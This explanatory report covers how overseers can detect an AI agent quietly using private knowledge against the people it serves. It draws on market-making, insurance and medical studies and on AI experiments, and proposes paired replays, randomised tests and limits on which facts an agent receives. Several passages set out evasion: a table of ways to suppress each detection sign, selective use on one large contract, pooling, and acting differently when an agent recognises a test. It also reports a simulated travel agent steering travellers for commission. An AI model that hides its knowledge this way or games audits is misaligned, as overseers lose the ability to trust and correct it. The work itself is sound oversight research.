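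Oberle and colleagues attribute the result to two opposing pressures. The informed dealer avoids harmful orders, which may leave more of them for its rivals and give them a reason to widen their spreads. But it also offers better prices, so a rival that widened its spread would lose harmless orders too. In the main version, the background quote absorbed most of the harmful orders that the informed dealer avoided. When the background quote was made to widen after bad trades, more of those orders reached the rivals, but the rivals' spreads still didn't widen. They also didn't widen with two or four dealers, or when the best price always traded first. When the background quote attracted only a quarter as many orders, the rivals' spreads narrowed.

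An overseer who waited for other dealers to become nervous would therefore have missed the informed one. Skew is a better clue, but it can lead an overseer to the wrong dealer. The rivals of a perfectly informed dealer copied it so well that their skew tracked the hidden state more closely (−0.235) than the skew of a dealer whose own signal was right 70% of the time (−0.202).

A real overseer can't see the hidden state, so they would have to compare the skew with the next price movement. In this game, the hidden state has a correlation of about 0.6 with that movement, so every skew correlation in the table shrinks by about 40%. By the formula above, the overseer would need at least 31 quotes to detect the perfect signal, about 535 to detect the 70% signal and more than 5,000 to detect the 55% one. The true numbers are somewhat higher because the hidden state lasts for five steps on average,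 so consecutive quotes partly repeat the same evidence.

An overseer with access to the dealer's software can check more directly, by blanking out the signal. Oberle and colleagues did this to trained dealers in a version where the informed dealer could change from game to game. A dealer used to a perfect signal earned 32.9 less per game without it. A dealer used to the 55% signal earned about 5 more, because it had learned to overreact to nearly useless information. An overseer looking for unusual profits would have missed that this dealer's quotes depended on private information.

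Oberle and colleagues warn that their numbers aren't estimates for real markets, because customers in the game trade regardless of price and the total amount of harmful trading is fixed. The trained dealers also hadn't found the best possible strategies. When a dealer that had learned without seeing its competitors' quotes replaced one of the uninformed dealers, it earned 12 to 25 more per game after some further training. Oberle and colleagues still suggest that regulators monitor how profits are distributed among dealers and how well each dealer's trades turn out, because payoffs responded more clearly than quotes did.

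Hidden knowledge is easier to see in this game because the signal is new at every step and soon goes out of date, so a dealer gains little by misleading its rivals. A dealer with a longer-lasting secret has more reason to quote against its own information, as Calcagno and Lovo's informed dealer sometimes does.

### Evidence from real dealers

In real markets, some dealers' prices regularly move first and others follow. *Informed Traders, Intervention, and Price Leadership* (1997) examined quotes for German marks against US dollars around the times when Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, intervened to influence the exchange rate. Deutsche Bank's quotes led those of other banks up to an hour before news reports of an intervention. From about 25 minutes before the report, Deutsche Bank's quotes and those of other banks influenced each other, as if the news had reached Deutsche Bank first,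 then its competitors and finally the public.

*Price Discovery on Foreign Exchange Markets with Differentially Informed Traders* (De Jong, Mahieu and colleagues, 1999) analyzed the same dataset with a method that doesn't fill in the gaps between a bank's quotes. It found that several large banks, German and foreign, tended to lead the market, but that Deutsche Bank's lead was no stronger on days when the Bundesbank was thought to have intervened. Calcagno and Lovo cite this study as confirming the earlier one, although its finding about intervention days was the opposite. *Price Leadership in the Spot Foreign Exchange Market* (Sapp, 2002) found that Chemical Bank usually moved first and that Deutsche Bank led around interventions, with quotes that reflected both its inventory and its information.

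All three studies find that some banks lead, but they differ on whether advance knowledge of interventions is the reason. A large bank could also lead because it sees more customer orders than its rivals do. Those orders are private information too, but an overseer would be wrong to treat them as evidence of a leak from the central bank.

Heidle and Li (2005), in *Information leakage and opportunistic behavior before analyst recommendations*, studied a more specific secret, a brokerage's upcoming change to its analyst's recommendation. They examined how the brokerage's own dealer quoted a Nasdaq share just before the analyst upgraded or downgraded it, using 844 such changes from 1999. In the hour and a half before an upgrade, the proportion of time that the dealer matched the market's best bid rose from 11% to as much as 15.7%. In the three hours before a downgrade, the proportion of time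 that it matched the best ask rose from 8.3% to as much as 13.2%. The dealer's price on the other side did not change significantly.

The rise before upgrades amounts to less than a minute and a half of extra time at the best bid in a half-hour period, which nobody would notice in a single case. Heidle and Li could detect it because they had hundreds of cases and compared each dealer both with its own behavior at the same time of day on 20 other days and with other dealers in the same share, whose behavior barely changed. Even so, they couldn't tell who had received the leak. Nasdaq dealers had to display their customers' orders, so the aggressive prices may have come from a customer who had heard about the report.

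An overseer could apply this design to a purchasing agent by comparing the lists it wrote in the weeks before each supplier's bankruptcy with its earlier lists and with other agents' lists from the same weeks. Agents that read the same newspapers should react to the same public warnings, so a change they all make is unlikely to come from one agent's private records.

Spreads are a less consistent clue. Calcagno and Lovo cite three studies in which the market's spread widened as an announcement approached, which fits their model. Heidle and Li found that spreads narrowed in the last half hour or hour before a recommendation, possibly because trading was heavier. In the currency data, de Jong and colleagues used only the midpoint between bid and ask because most banks' spreads were round numbers.

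### What an informed insurer's records should show

Brunnermeier and colleagues derive a testable sign of hidden knowledge from their insurance model. If customers draw correct inferences, the insurer should offer the same menu in many situations, so its menus should form clusters rather than vary smoothly with risk. But a company may also use a few standard menus because they are cheaper to run, just as the currency dealers may have used round numbers for convenience.

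If customers don't learn from the menu, the most generous cover should go to the people least likely to claim. In the raw French car insurance figures, people with comprehensive cover did make fewer claims, but public facts explained the difference. The same pattern would also appear if cautious customers bought more cover and claimed less, even if the insurer had no hidden knowledge.

An overseer with records from many regions or products might tell these explanations apart by checking whether the overinsured group changes between them. In the model, the insurer oversells to whichever group is wrongly worried, which is the indulgent customers in some markets and the disciplined ones in others. If caution were the cause, the same kind of people would probably buy more cover everywhere.

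### Innocent causes and ways to hide

A dealer that has only studied public data carefully can quote prices as if it had private information. *Market Making with Fads, Informed, and Uninformed Traders* (Barucci, Mathieu and Sánchez-Betancourt, 2026) models a price that sometimes drifts away from an asset's underlying value and later returns. The dealer in the model can estimate this drift from past prices. When the price seems too high, the dealer moves its ask closer to the market price and its bid further away, even if it has no stock to sell. These quotes would predict the later fall, so an overseer whose record left out the price history would wrongly conclude that the dealer had private information.

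The table lists each sign with its commonest innocent cause and a way to suppress it.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How the offerer could suppress it |
|---|---|---|
| Offers predict outcomes better than public facts do | The record lacks a public fact, or the offer affected the outcome | Use the information only occasionally |
| Skew matches later price changes | Too much stock, analysis of past prices, or copying a rival | Sometimes lean the wrong way |
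| Spread is unusually narrow | Low costs or eagerness for business | Match rivals' spreads |
| Other offerers' prices follow | Faster reaction to public news | Let a rival move first |
| One price becomes more aggressive before news | The dealer is displaying a customer's order | Trade at other dealers' prices instead |
| The market's spread widens before news | Dealers fear informed customers | Trade less on the information near the announcement |
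| A few menus serve many situations | Standard menus cost less | Add differences that don't matter |
| The most generous cover goes to people least likely to claim | Cautious people buy more insurance | Oversell by smaller amounts |
| Profits are unusually high | Skill, low costs or luck | Give up some profitable trades |

Checking every sign makes a false alarm more likely. If the nine signs were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, 37% of innocent systems would trigger at least one. An overseer should choose in advance which signs to test, or require stronger evidence for each.

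Most ways of hiding private knowledge reduce what an agent can gain from it. Suppose an agent's lists would have a partial correlation of 0.3 with supplier failures if it always used its private records. If it used them only one time in three and otherwise chose as if it knew nothing, the correlation would fall to 0.1. The overseer would then need about 782 cases instead of 85 to detect the correlation, but the agent would lose two-thirds of the potential gain. In general, halving how often an agent uses its information roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to catch it.

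An agent can hide its private information while giving up less of the gain if it uses the information selectively. Suppose the information is worth $50 on each of 99 small orders and $5,000 on one large contract. An agent that uses it only on the contract keeps about half of the total gain and leaves a single case in the record. No statistical test can work with one case, so the overseer would have to investigate the largest decisions individually.

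An AI system could learn to hide its knowledge in these ways without planning to. If a company retrained its agent every time an audit flagged it, the training would favor versions that passed the audit. Some of those versions would have stopped using private information, and others would use it in ways the audit didn't measure.

### Offers that never change

Pooling defeats the test. If the purchasing agent always lists Arden, Brook and Calder in alphabetical order, the list is the same whether Calder is failing or sound, so it can't be correlated with the outcome, however many records the overseer collects. The overseer also can't distinguish it from the list of an agent that has never seen a payment record.

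An agent that pools gives up whatever it could have gained by fitting its terms to the facts, and the size of that loss depends largely on who is choosing. In the earlier examples, the insurer with rational customers would lose only about $10 per customer by always offering the same menu, while Cave and Gelsomini's dealer could triple its profit from naive customers by abandoning the pooled quote. An agent facing easily misled customers therefore has more reason to vary its terms, and that variation gives an overseer more to find.

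Under partial pooling, the insurer's offers reveal its hidden knowledge only in some situations. Under its best rule, the insurer used a single policy in four situations out of five, and records from those four alone would show no sign of what it knew. Records from the fifth would show menus that changed with the risk, so the overseer needs data from as wide a range of markets as possible.

An agent that followed Myerson's inscrutability principle might always ask the manager to approve "an order from the most suitable of our three suppliers" and choose the supplier only after the manager agrees. The overseer therefore needs a record of what the agent did after each approval, and has to test whether those choices also predict outcomes.

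## Experiments an overseer can run

An overseer who can run the agent on test cases can change one thing at a time, such as the agent's motive, its information or the options on its list. The overseer can learn more this way than from records of past offers, which can show that an agent has hidden knowledge but rarely show who benefits from it.

Economists have tested whether doctors prescribe differently when they profit from the prescription. Some Chinese hospitals paid doctors a share of the drug sales they generated. According to *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*, Currie and colleagues sent trained actors to see doctors about a viral sore throat, which doesn't call for antibiotics. Some actors said they would buy their medicine at the hospital, and others said they would go to an outside pharmacy. The share of visits that ended with an antibiotic prescription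 fell from 85% to 14% when the doctor had nothing to gain.

### The same request with and without the motive

In a paired replay, an overseer gives an AI agent the same request twice, once with the suspected motive and once without. This is possible because an agent that starts afresh each time wouldn't notice the repetition.

In *TourMart*, Liu (2026) ran a version of this experiment on a simulated travel agent. The agent, a small language model (Qwen2.5-7B), was instructed to maximize the platform's commission. It wrote messages recommending flight and hotel packages to invented travelers. A second language model, standing in for the traveler, read each message and rated how well the package seemed to fit, how trustworthy the message seemed, and how risky and urgent the purchase seemed. It then rated the same package for the same traveler from a template that gave only the price, the commission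 rate and any extras.

A fixed formula turned these scores into a decision. The traveler accepted if the package's value minus its price, plus an adjustment for the message, reached a set threshold. The adjustment was:

Budget × (0.03 × fit + 0.015 × trust − 0.025 × risk + 0.01 × urgency)

For a traveler with $2,000 to spend, a message that raises the fit score from 0 to 0.5 makes the package seem $30 more valuable. The table shows the results for 143 pairs.

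| Model that read the messages | Accepted after the agent's message | Accepted after the template | Difference | Decisions changed to yes / to no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 56.64% | 48.95% | +7.69 points | 12 / 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.34% | 60.84% | +3.50 points | 5 / 0 |

Only the changed decisions count in the significance test. If the message made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Thirteen tosses split at least as unevenly as 12 to 1 with probability 0.003. Five tosses all land the same way with probability 0.0625, so five changes cannot meet the usual 5% standard. Liu later ran the Llama reader on 270 pairs. It changed eight decisions, all to yes, a difference of 2.96 percentage points (p = 0.008).

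No real traveler took part in the test, which is its biggest limitation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks and found that the simulated users were more cooperative and pushed back less when something went wrong. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a customer-service agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer, which is more than the entire 7.69-point effect in the travel test. The travel test therefore measures how one language model scores another's messages, and nobody knows how close that is to the effect on people.

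The figure also covers only travelers who were already close to accepting or refusing, so it doesn't mean that the agent steers 8% of all bookings. And the agent wasn't very good at selling. By TourMart's own check, 56% of its messages were refusals or hedges, well over the 20% limit.

Comparing the agent's message with the template doesn't isolate the effect of the agent's motive, because the template also differs in length and tone and discloses the commission. A friendly message from an agent with no interest in commission might also have won more acceptances than a price list. Liu's simulation included an agent instructed to maximize travelers' welfare, which would have made a fairer comparison, but the replay didn't use it. The replay also kept the recommended package fixed, so it measured steering by wording and missed any steering in the choice of package.

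Switching the direction of the motive, as Li's test of sponsored questions did, avoids some of these problems because both runs contain a sponsor. The sponsored product was better for the shopper in 16 of the 40 cases, and all the harm from the slanted question came in the other 24. An AI judge reviewed the visible conversation in 20 of the slanted cases and found the final recommendation consistent with the evidence every time, although five shoppers had ended up with a noticeably worse product. The judge did mark the questions as one-sided when asked about them separately.

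If the overseer assigns the motive at random, as Salvi and colleagues did with sponsored books, real participants each need to see only one version.

### Changing what the AI knows

Liu also varied how much the travel agent knew about each traveler's tastes. The message raised acceptance by 14.55 points when the agent knew the most and by 6.52 points when it knew the least, but made no difference when it knew a medium amount. With only about fifty pairs in each group, these results don't show a clear pattern. Knowing a traveler's tastes is also different from knowing how the options will turn out.

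An overseer can test how an agent uses knowledge of outcomes by varying both its information and its motive. For example, the overseer could build test cases around suppliers, a fifth of which will fail. In half the cases, the agent sees payment records that reveal which suppliers will fail, and in the other half it sees only public facts. The overseer also varies the agent's instructions, rewarding on-time deliveries, which the manager wants, in half the cases and the number of orders the agent handles in the other half. That number rises when a supplier fails, because the failure leads to a second order.

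This gives four combinations. The table shows, for each of five kinds of agent, how often the supplier at the top of the list fails. All the numbers are invented.

| Agent | Deliveries rewarded, no records | Deliveries rewarded, records | Orders rewarded, no records | Orders rewarded, records | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses its knowledge for whatever it is rewarded for | 16% | 4% | 24% | 45% | 33 |
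| Always uses its knowledge to help | 16% | 4% | 16% | 4% | 0 |
| Follows the reward but ignores the records | 16% | 16% | 24% | 24% | 0 |
| Lists suppliers out of habit | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Uses the records only when deliveries are rewarded | 16% | 4% | 24% | 24% | 12 |

For the agent in the top row, the records lower the failure rate by 12 points when its interests agree with the manager's and raise it by 21 points when they conflict. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 33 points. The interaction is zero for an agent that always helps and for a biased agent that has no use for the records.

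Looking at only half of the design could mislead the overseer. If deliveries were rewarded in every test, the agent in the top row would look exactly like the one that always helps. If records were available in every test, the gap between 4% and 45% would include both the use of hidden knowledge and ordinary bias, which accounts for 8 of the 41 points.

A positive interaction isn't enough to show exploitation. The agent in the bottom row stops helping when its interests conflict with the manager's, but it never uses the records to make the manager worse off. The overseer should therefore also check whether the records raise the failure rate when the interests conflict.

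The agent's own reward is also worth recording. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' informed bargainers tried to mislead the other side but got no better prices. An overseer who saw only that the other side did well might have missed the attempt.

*Insurance coverage and agency problems in doctor prescriptions* (Lu, 2014) reports a real experiment with this structure, although it varied patients' insurance instead of doctors' knowledge. Two testers made 196 visits to leading Beijing hospitals, posing as relatives of a patient who lived elsewhere. They randomly varied whether they said the patient was insured, and whether they said he would buy his drugs at the hospital, where the doctor could earn money from the sale, or in his home town. The table shows the average monthly cost of the drugs prescribed for diabetes and high blood pressure.

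| | Doctor could earn from the sale | Doctor couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Insured patient | 425 yuan | 325 yuan |
| Uninsured patient | 299 yuan | 307 yuan |

Doctors who could profit charged insured patients 126 yuan more than uninsured ones. Among doctors with nothing to gain, prescriptions for the two groups differed by 17 yuan, which could easily be chance. If doctors were being considerate and choosing better drugs for patients who could afford them, those with nothing to gain would have done so too. One of the two invented patients had a blood-fat reading that didn't need treatment. Among doctors who could profit, 64% prescribed a drug for it if he was insured and 40% if he wasn't. Among the other doctors, the figures were 28% and 40%.

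The easiest way to vary an AI's knowledge is to give it a made-up fact. In *Language-Action Decoupling* (2026), two AI traders each receive a private tip that is right 70% of the time and decide whether to share it, while the firm's founder puts them under more or less pressure to compete. The simulator can calculate when sharing a tip would have made the firm more money, so it can count withheld tips without anyone having to judge the traders' intentions. The experiment varies the pressure but always gives the traders a tip. Erlei and Meub likewise ran 600 one-round markets with four different objectives, but their AI experts always learned what was wrong with a customer before treating them, so neither experiment tests an uninformed AI.

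Interactions also take more data to detect than simple differences. By the usual approximation, reliably detecting the 33-point interaction would take about 44 test cases for each of the four combinations. A 10-point interaction would take about 500 for each, or 2,000 in all, four times as many as a simple comparison of two groups that differ by 10 points.

### Restoring what the AI left out

An overseer with a full list of the options can check whether the agent left out a better one. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026) did this for housing. Three recent OpenAI and Anthropic models recommended apartments to 150 invented renters, each from a pool of 120 real New York listings. Lo counted a recommendation as clearly beaten if the same pool contained a listing that was cheaper, had a shorter commute and had at least as many bedrooms.

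The models nearly always stayed within the renter's stated limits, but 39% of their recommendations were clearly worse than another available listing. The better listing was typically $900 a month cheaper. Nobody had given the models a reason to favor expensive apartments. They seem to have had trouble searching long lists, since the cheapest suitable listing appeared in 94% of answers when there were 10 candidates and in 54% when there were 80. An overseer who finds that a better option is missing therefore knows that the chooser is worse off, but not whether the model left it out on purpose.

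The share of beaten recommendations also depends heavily on the pool. It ranged from 18% to 51% as Lo changed the pool's size and the number of unsuitable listings, while the extra rent stayed between $518 and $564 a month. An overseer comparing two agents would therefore do better to measure the loss in dollars.

The overseer can measure how an omission affects people's choices by restoring omitted options at random. For example, if the agent lists three suppliers, the overseer can take a random half of the lists and add a supplier that the agent left out. The table applies this test to the three agents that screened 100 suppliers, 20 of which will fail. It also includes a fourth, exploiting agent, which lists 40 suppliers, 18 of which will fail. The numbers are invented and based on the assumption that managers can't tell the suppliers apart and pick one at random.

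| Agent | Chosen supplier fails, original list | Chosen supplier fails, with one omitted supplier restored |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0% | 25% |
| Commission | 12% | 18% |
| Habitual | 14% | 19% |
| Exploiting | 45% | 35% |

The restored supplier helps managers only if the agent had been hiding good options. With the commission agent, it leaves managers worse off, so the test does not detect that agent's failure to use its records to help the manager.

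This experiment could hurt people who rely on a careful agent. A quarter of its managers would end up with a failing supplier that the agent had rightly left out. An overseer should use simulated orders or past cases where possible, or agree in advance to cover any losses.

An overseer can isolate why an agent omits an option by randomizing the options' details. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes a mock online store that randomly varies the page layout, product attributes and promotional badges to see what makes AI shopping agents buy. An overseer could use the same method on an agent that draws up lists instead of buying. If the overseer randomly chooses which test suppliers pay a fee, sound and failing firms are equally likely to pay it, so any preference for the paying firms must come from the fee. Adding suppliers can also reveal an agent's preferences, as in Kops and Tsakas's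 analysis of agents that change their pick when the list gets longer.

Sometimes the missing item is a question. When the answer to a slanted question left too much doubt about a shopper's tastes, Li added a neutral question. The average loss fell from more than 0.05 on Li's scale to 0.0008, the same as if the assistant had asked the neutral question first, but 60% of the shoppers had to answer the extra question. Maier and colleagues asked for a table of all flights, which had a similar effect on sponsored recommendations.

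### Asking a second adviser

The manager could also check the agent's advice with a personal AI assistant. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) shows that this may achieve little if the agent can predict the assistant's answer. In the paper's model, an adviser recommends a number and wants the final decision to match a target. The decision-maker averages the recommendation with their own first estimate and, if they ask for it, the assistant's number, giving more weight to the sources they trust more. The adviser can predict the assistant's answer, for example by putting the same question to the same system, but may not know whether the decision-maker will ask.

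Suppose the manager and the assistant both think the factory needs 50 crates of bearings, the agent wants an order of 70, and the manager gives equal weight to every source.

| Chance that the manager asks the assistant | Agent recommends | Order if the manager doesn't ask | Order if the manager asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 70 | |
| 50% | 96.2 | 73.1 | 65.4 |
| 100% | 110 | | 70 |

If the manager always asks, the agent exaggerates a little more and still gets exactly what it wants. The general formula for the adviser's average squared error is:

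Loss = (target − assistant's number)² × p(1 − p)t² / ((1 − p)(1 + t)² + p)

Here p is the chance that the decision-maker asks the assistant, and t is the weight on the assistant divided by the combined weight on the other two sources, which is 0.5 in the example. The loss is zero when p is 0 or 1. In the example, it is highest when the manager asks 60% of the time.

However, the adviser's loss doesn't help the manager. The order still averages 69.2 crates when the manager asks half the time. An unpredictable assistant doesn't solve the problem either. If it were equally likely to say 40 or 60, and the manager always asked, the order would be about 67 or 73, averaging 70.

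A limit on how far the agent can exaggerate helps much more. If the agent couldn't plausibly recommend more than 90 crates, asking the assistant would cut the order from 70 to about 63. The decision-maker in the model takes every number at face value. A suspicious manager would also get more from the second opinion, because a recommendation of 110 beside one of 50 needs explaining.

An overseer can test for this behavior by giving an agent the same request with and without telling it that the manager will consult a particular assistant. If the agent's recommendation moves away from the assistant's known answer when it is told, the agent is trying to influence the manager's final decision rather than just reporting its own estimate. An honest adviser might do the same to correct an assistant's mistake, so the overseer also has to check whether the change brings the order closer to what the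 factory needs.

Liu and Sinchaisri tested whether a city's AI system could correct for a personal AI assistant's error, using 69 people who made forecasts for an imaginary city. When people saw recommendations from both, they gave a weight of 0.35 to their own first estimate, 0.37 to the city's system and 0.28 to the assistant. When the city's system offset the assistant's error, the average error in the final forecasts fell from 30.3 to 24.9, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. The researchers set the recommendations in advance instead of taking them from real AI systems.

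People also have to make the effort to ask. When participants had to type a four-character code to see the assistant's advice, they got it in 51% of rounds. With a ten-character code and a time limit of eight or ten seconds, they got it in 25%. Twenty of the 69 participants never got it in any round that required a code. A manager busy running a production line may be no more persistent than the participants were.

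A second adviser is harder to neutralize if it brings its own options, as the rival insurer did in Brunnermeier and colleagues' model. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) finds that several competing AI systems with different biases can serve a user almost as well as one unbiased system if some weighted mixture of their aims comes close to the user's own. A manager who cares about both price and reliability could benefit from one agent that gives too much weight to price and another that gives too much weight to reliability. Two agents that both favor suppliers who pay a fee would be much less useful.

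### Choosing which facts to reveal

If the tests leave the overseer unsure about an agent, the overseer can limit the facts it may use. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study this choice for a hospital whose AI may be helpful or hostile. The hospital knows what share of patients need a treatment and decides which other facts about them to give the AI. The AI then reports how those facts relate to the need for treatment, and the hospital treats any group in which at least half the patients seem to need it. A hostile AI can lie, but its report must match the overall share the hospital already knows.

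The same model applies to the decision to drop suppliers. Suppose 20 of 100 suppliers will fail, and dropping a failing one gains as much as dropping a sound one loses. The table shows what could happen depending on how many suppliers the agent can single out.

| Suppliers the agent can single out | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody dropped | Nobody dropped |
| 5 | 5 failing suppliers dropped | 5 sound suppliers dropped |
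| 20 | 20 failing suppliers dropped | 20 sound suppliers dropped |

When five suppliers are singled out, the agent can't persuade the manager to drop the other 95. It would have to claim that at least 48 of them were failing, and the manager knows that only 20 are. This protection reduces accuracy, because even an honest agent can then identify only 5 of the 20 failing suppliers.

In this example, the manager gets the best average result by letting the agent single out 20 suppliers if the chance that it is hostile is below one half, and none if the chance is above one half. A number in between makes sense for a manager who can tolerate only a few wrongly dropped suppliers.

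The choice is harder when the overall share is between one third and two thirds, because a hostile AI then has more ways to lie. Suppose 40% of patients need a treatment, and a new fact divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and an honest AI says so. A hostile AI could instead report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two thirds of the larger group do. That also adds up to 40% of all patients, so the hospital can't detect the lie and treats the 60% who don't need it. By Fudenberg and Liang's formulas, the hospital should reveal this fact only if the chance of a hostile AI is below one third. If the chance is between one third and one half, it should reveal a fact that singles out only about a fifth of patients, and if the chance is above one half, it should reveal nothing.

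The limit works even if the AI secretly knows everything about the patients, because the hospital acts only on groups that it defined itself. But the model covers a single decision and only two kinds of AI, one that is completely helpful and one that always wants the worst for the hospital. A commission agent is neither, since it has no interest in harm for its own sake. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) allows for partial disagreement and finds that handing over one type of decision can be sensible even if an AI's aims differ somewhat, provided that the AI is accurate enough, while handing over every decision requires almost perfect agreement.

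### What can defeat the tests

An agent may behave differently if it recognizes a test, so a good result in any of these experiments means little if the agent could tell the test from real work. Fudenberg and Liang describe a proposal by Chen and colleagues (2024) to mix tests with real tasks without revealing which is which. In that model, an AI that can't fully remember earlier tests eventually either gives itself away or behaves well all the time to avoid detection. The method requires many tests that look just like real work.

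An overseer can also compare test results with normal use. If an agent ignores payment records in every test, but its everyday lists predict supplier failures better than public facts do, the difference needs investigating.

Oberle and colleagues could blank out their dealer's signal because it came in through a separate input. A language model may instead have learned about a supplier from its training text, and no one can simply delete that knowledge. An overseer could hide the supplier's name, but *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) points out that this can also remove useful public information. If an agent does worse when "Calder" becomes "Supplier C", it may have lost a private memory of Calder's troubles or just the ability to look up how old the firm is.

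That paper suggests comparing the model's accuracy on events from before and after the end of its training data. If the model, with names visible, predicts the earlier events no better than the later ones, it probably isn't relying on remembered outcomes, and any drop in accuracy after hiding the names comes from lost information. This assumes that the earlier and later events are equally hard to predict.

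The problem is worse when outcomes arrive late. An overseer who wants quick answers might test the AI on suppliers from 2024, whose fate is now known, but a model trained in 2026 may have learned it too. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training chat models only on text from before a fixed date. *DatedGPT* (2026) does the same and compares models from different years. A trading strategy based on its models' reading of news headlines earned 28.3 basis points (hundredths of a percent) with models whose training data couldn't have included later events, and 33.0 with a model whose data could. An overseer could use such a pair of models to vary whether the AI knows the outcomes, but the result might not apply to the more capable agent that the factory uses.

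Rare misuse is the hardest to detect. If an agent misuses its knowledge in one decision out of every thousand, an overseer who runs a thousand representative tests has a 37% chance of seeing no misuse. The overseer needs about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of catching at least one case. Model calls are cheap enough for that, since Lo made nearly 10,000 for $57. Realistic test cases cost much more to write, and even thousands of them won't catch the misuse if it happens only in a kind of contract that the tests leave out.

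The overseer also can't experiment freely on the real annual contract, because the factory signs it only once and a bad supplier could stop production. They can run the agent beforehand on many invented versions of the contract, with different suppliers failing each time. For the real one, it would be safer to get a second list of suppliers from a separate source and limit how many the agent can rule out on its own.
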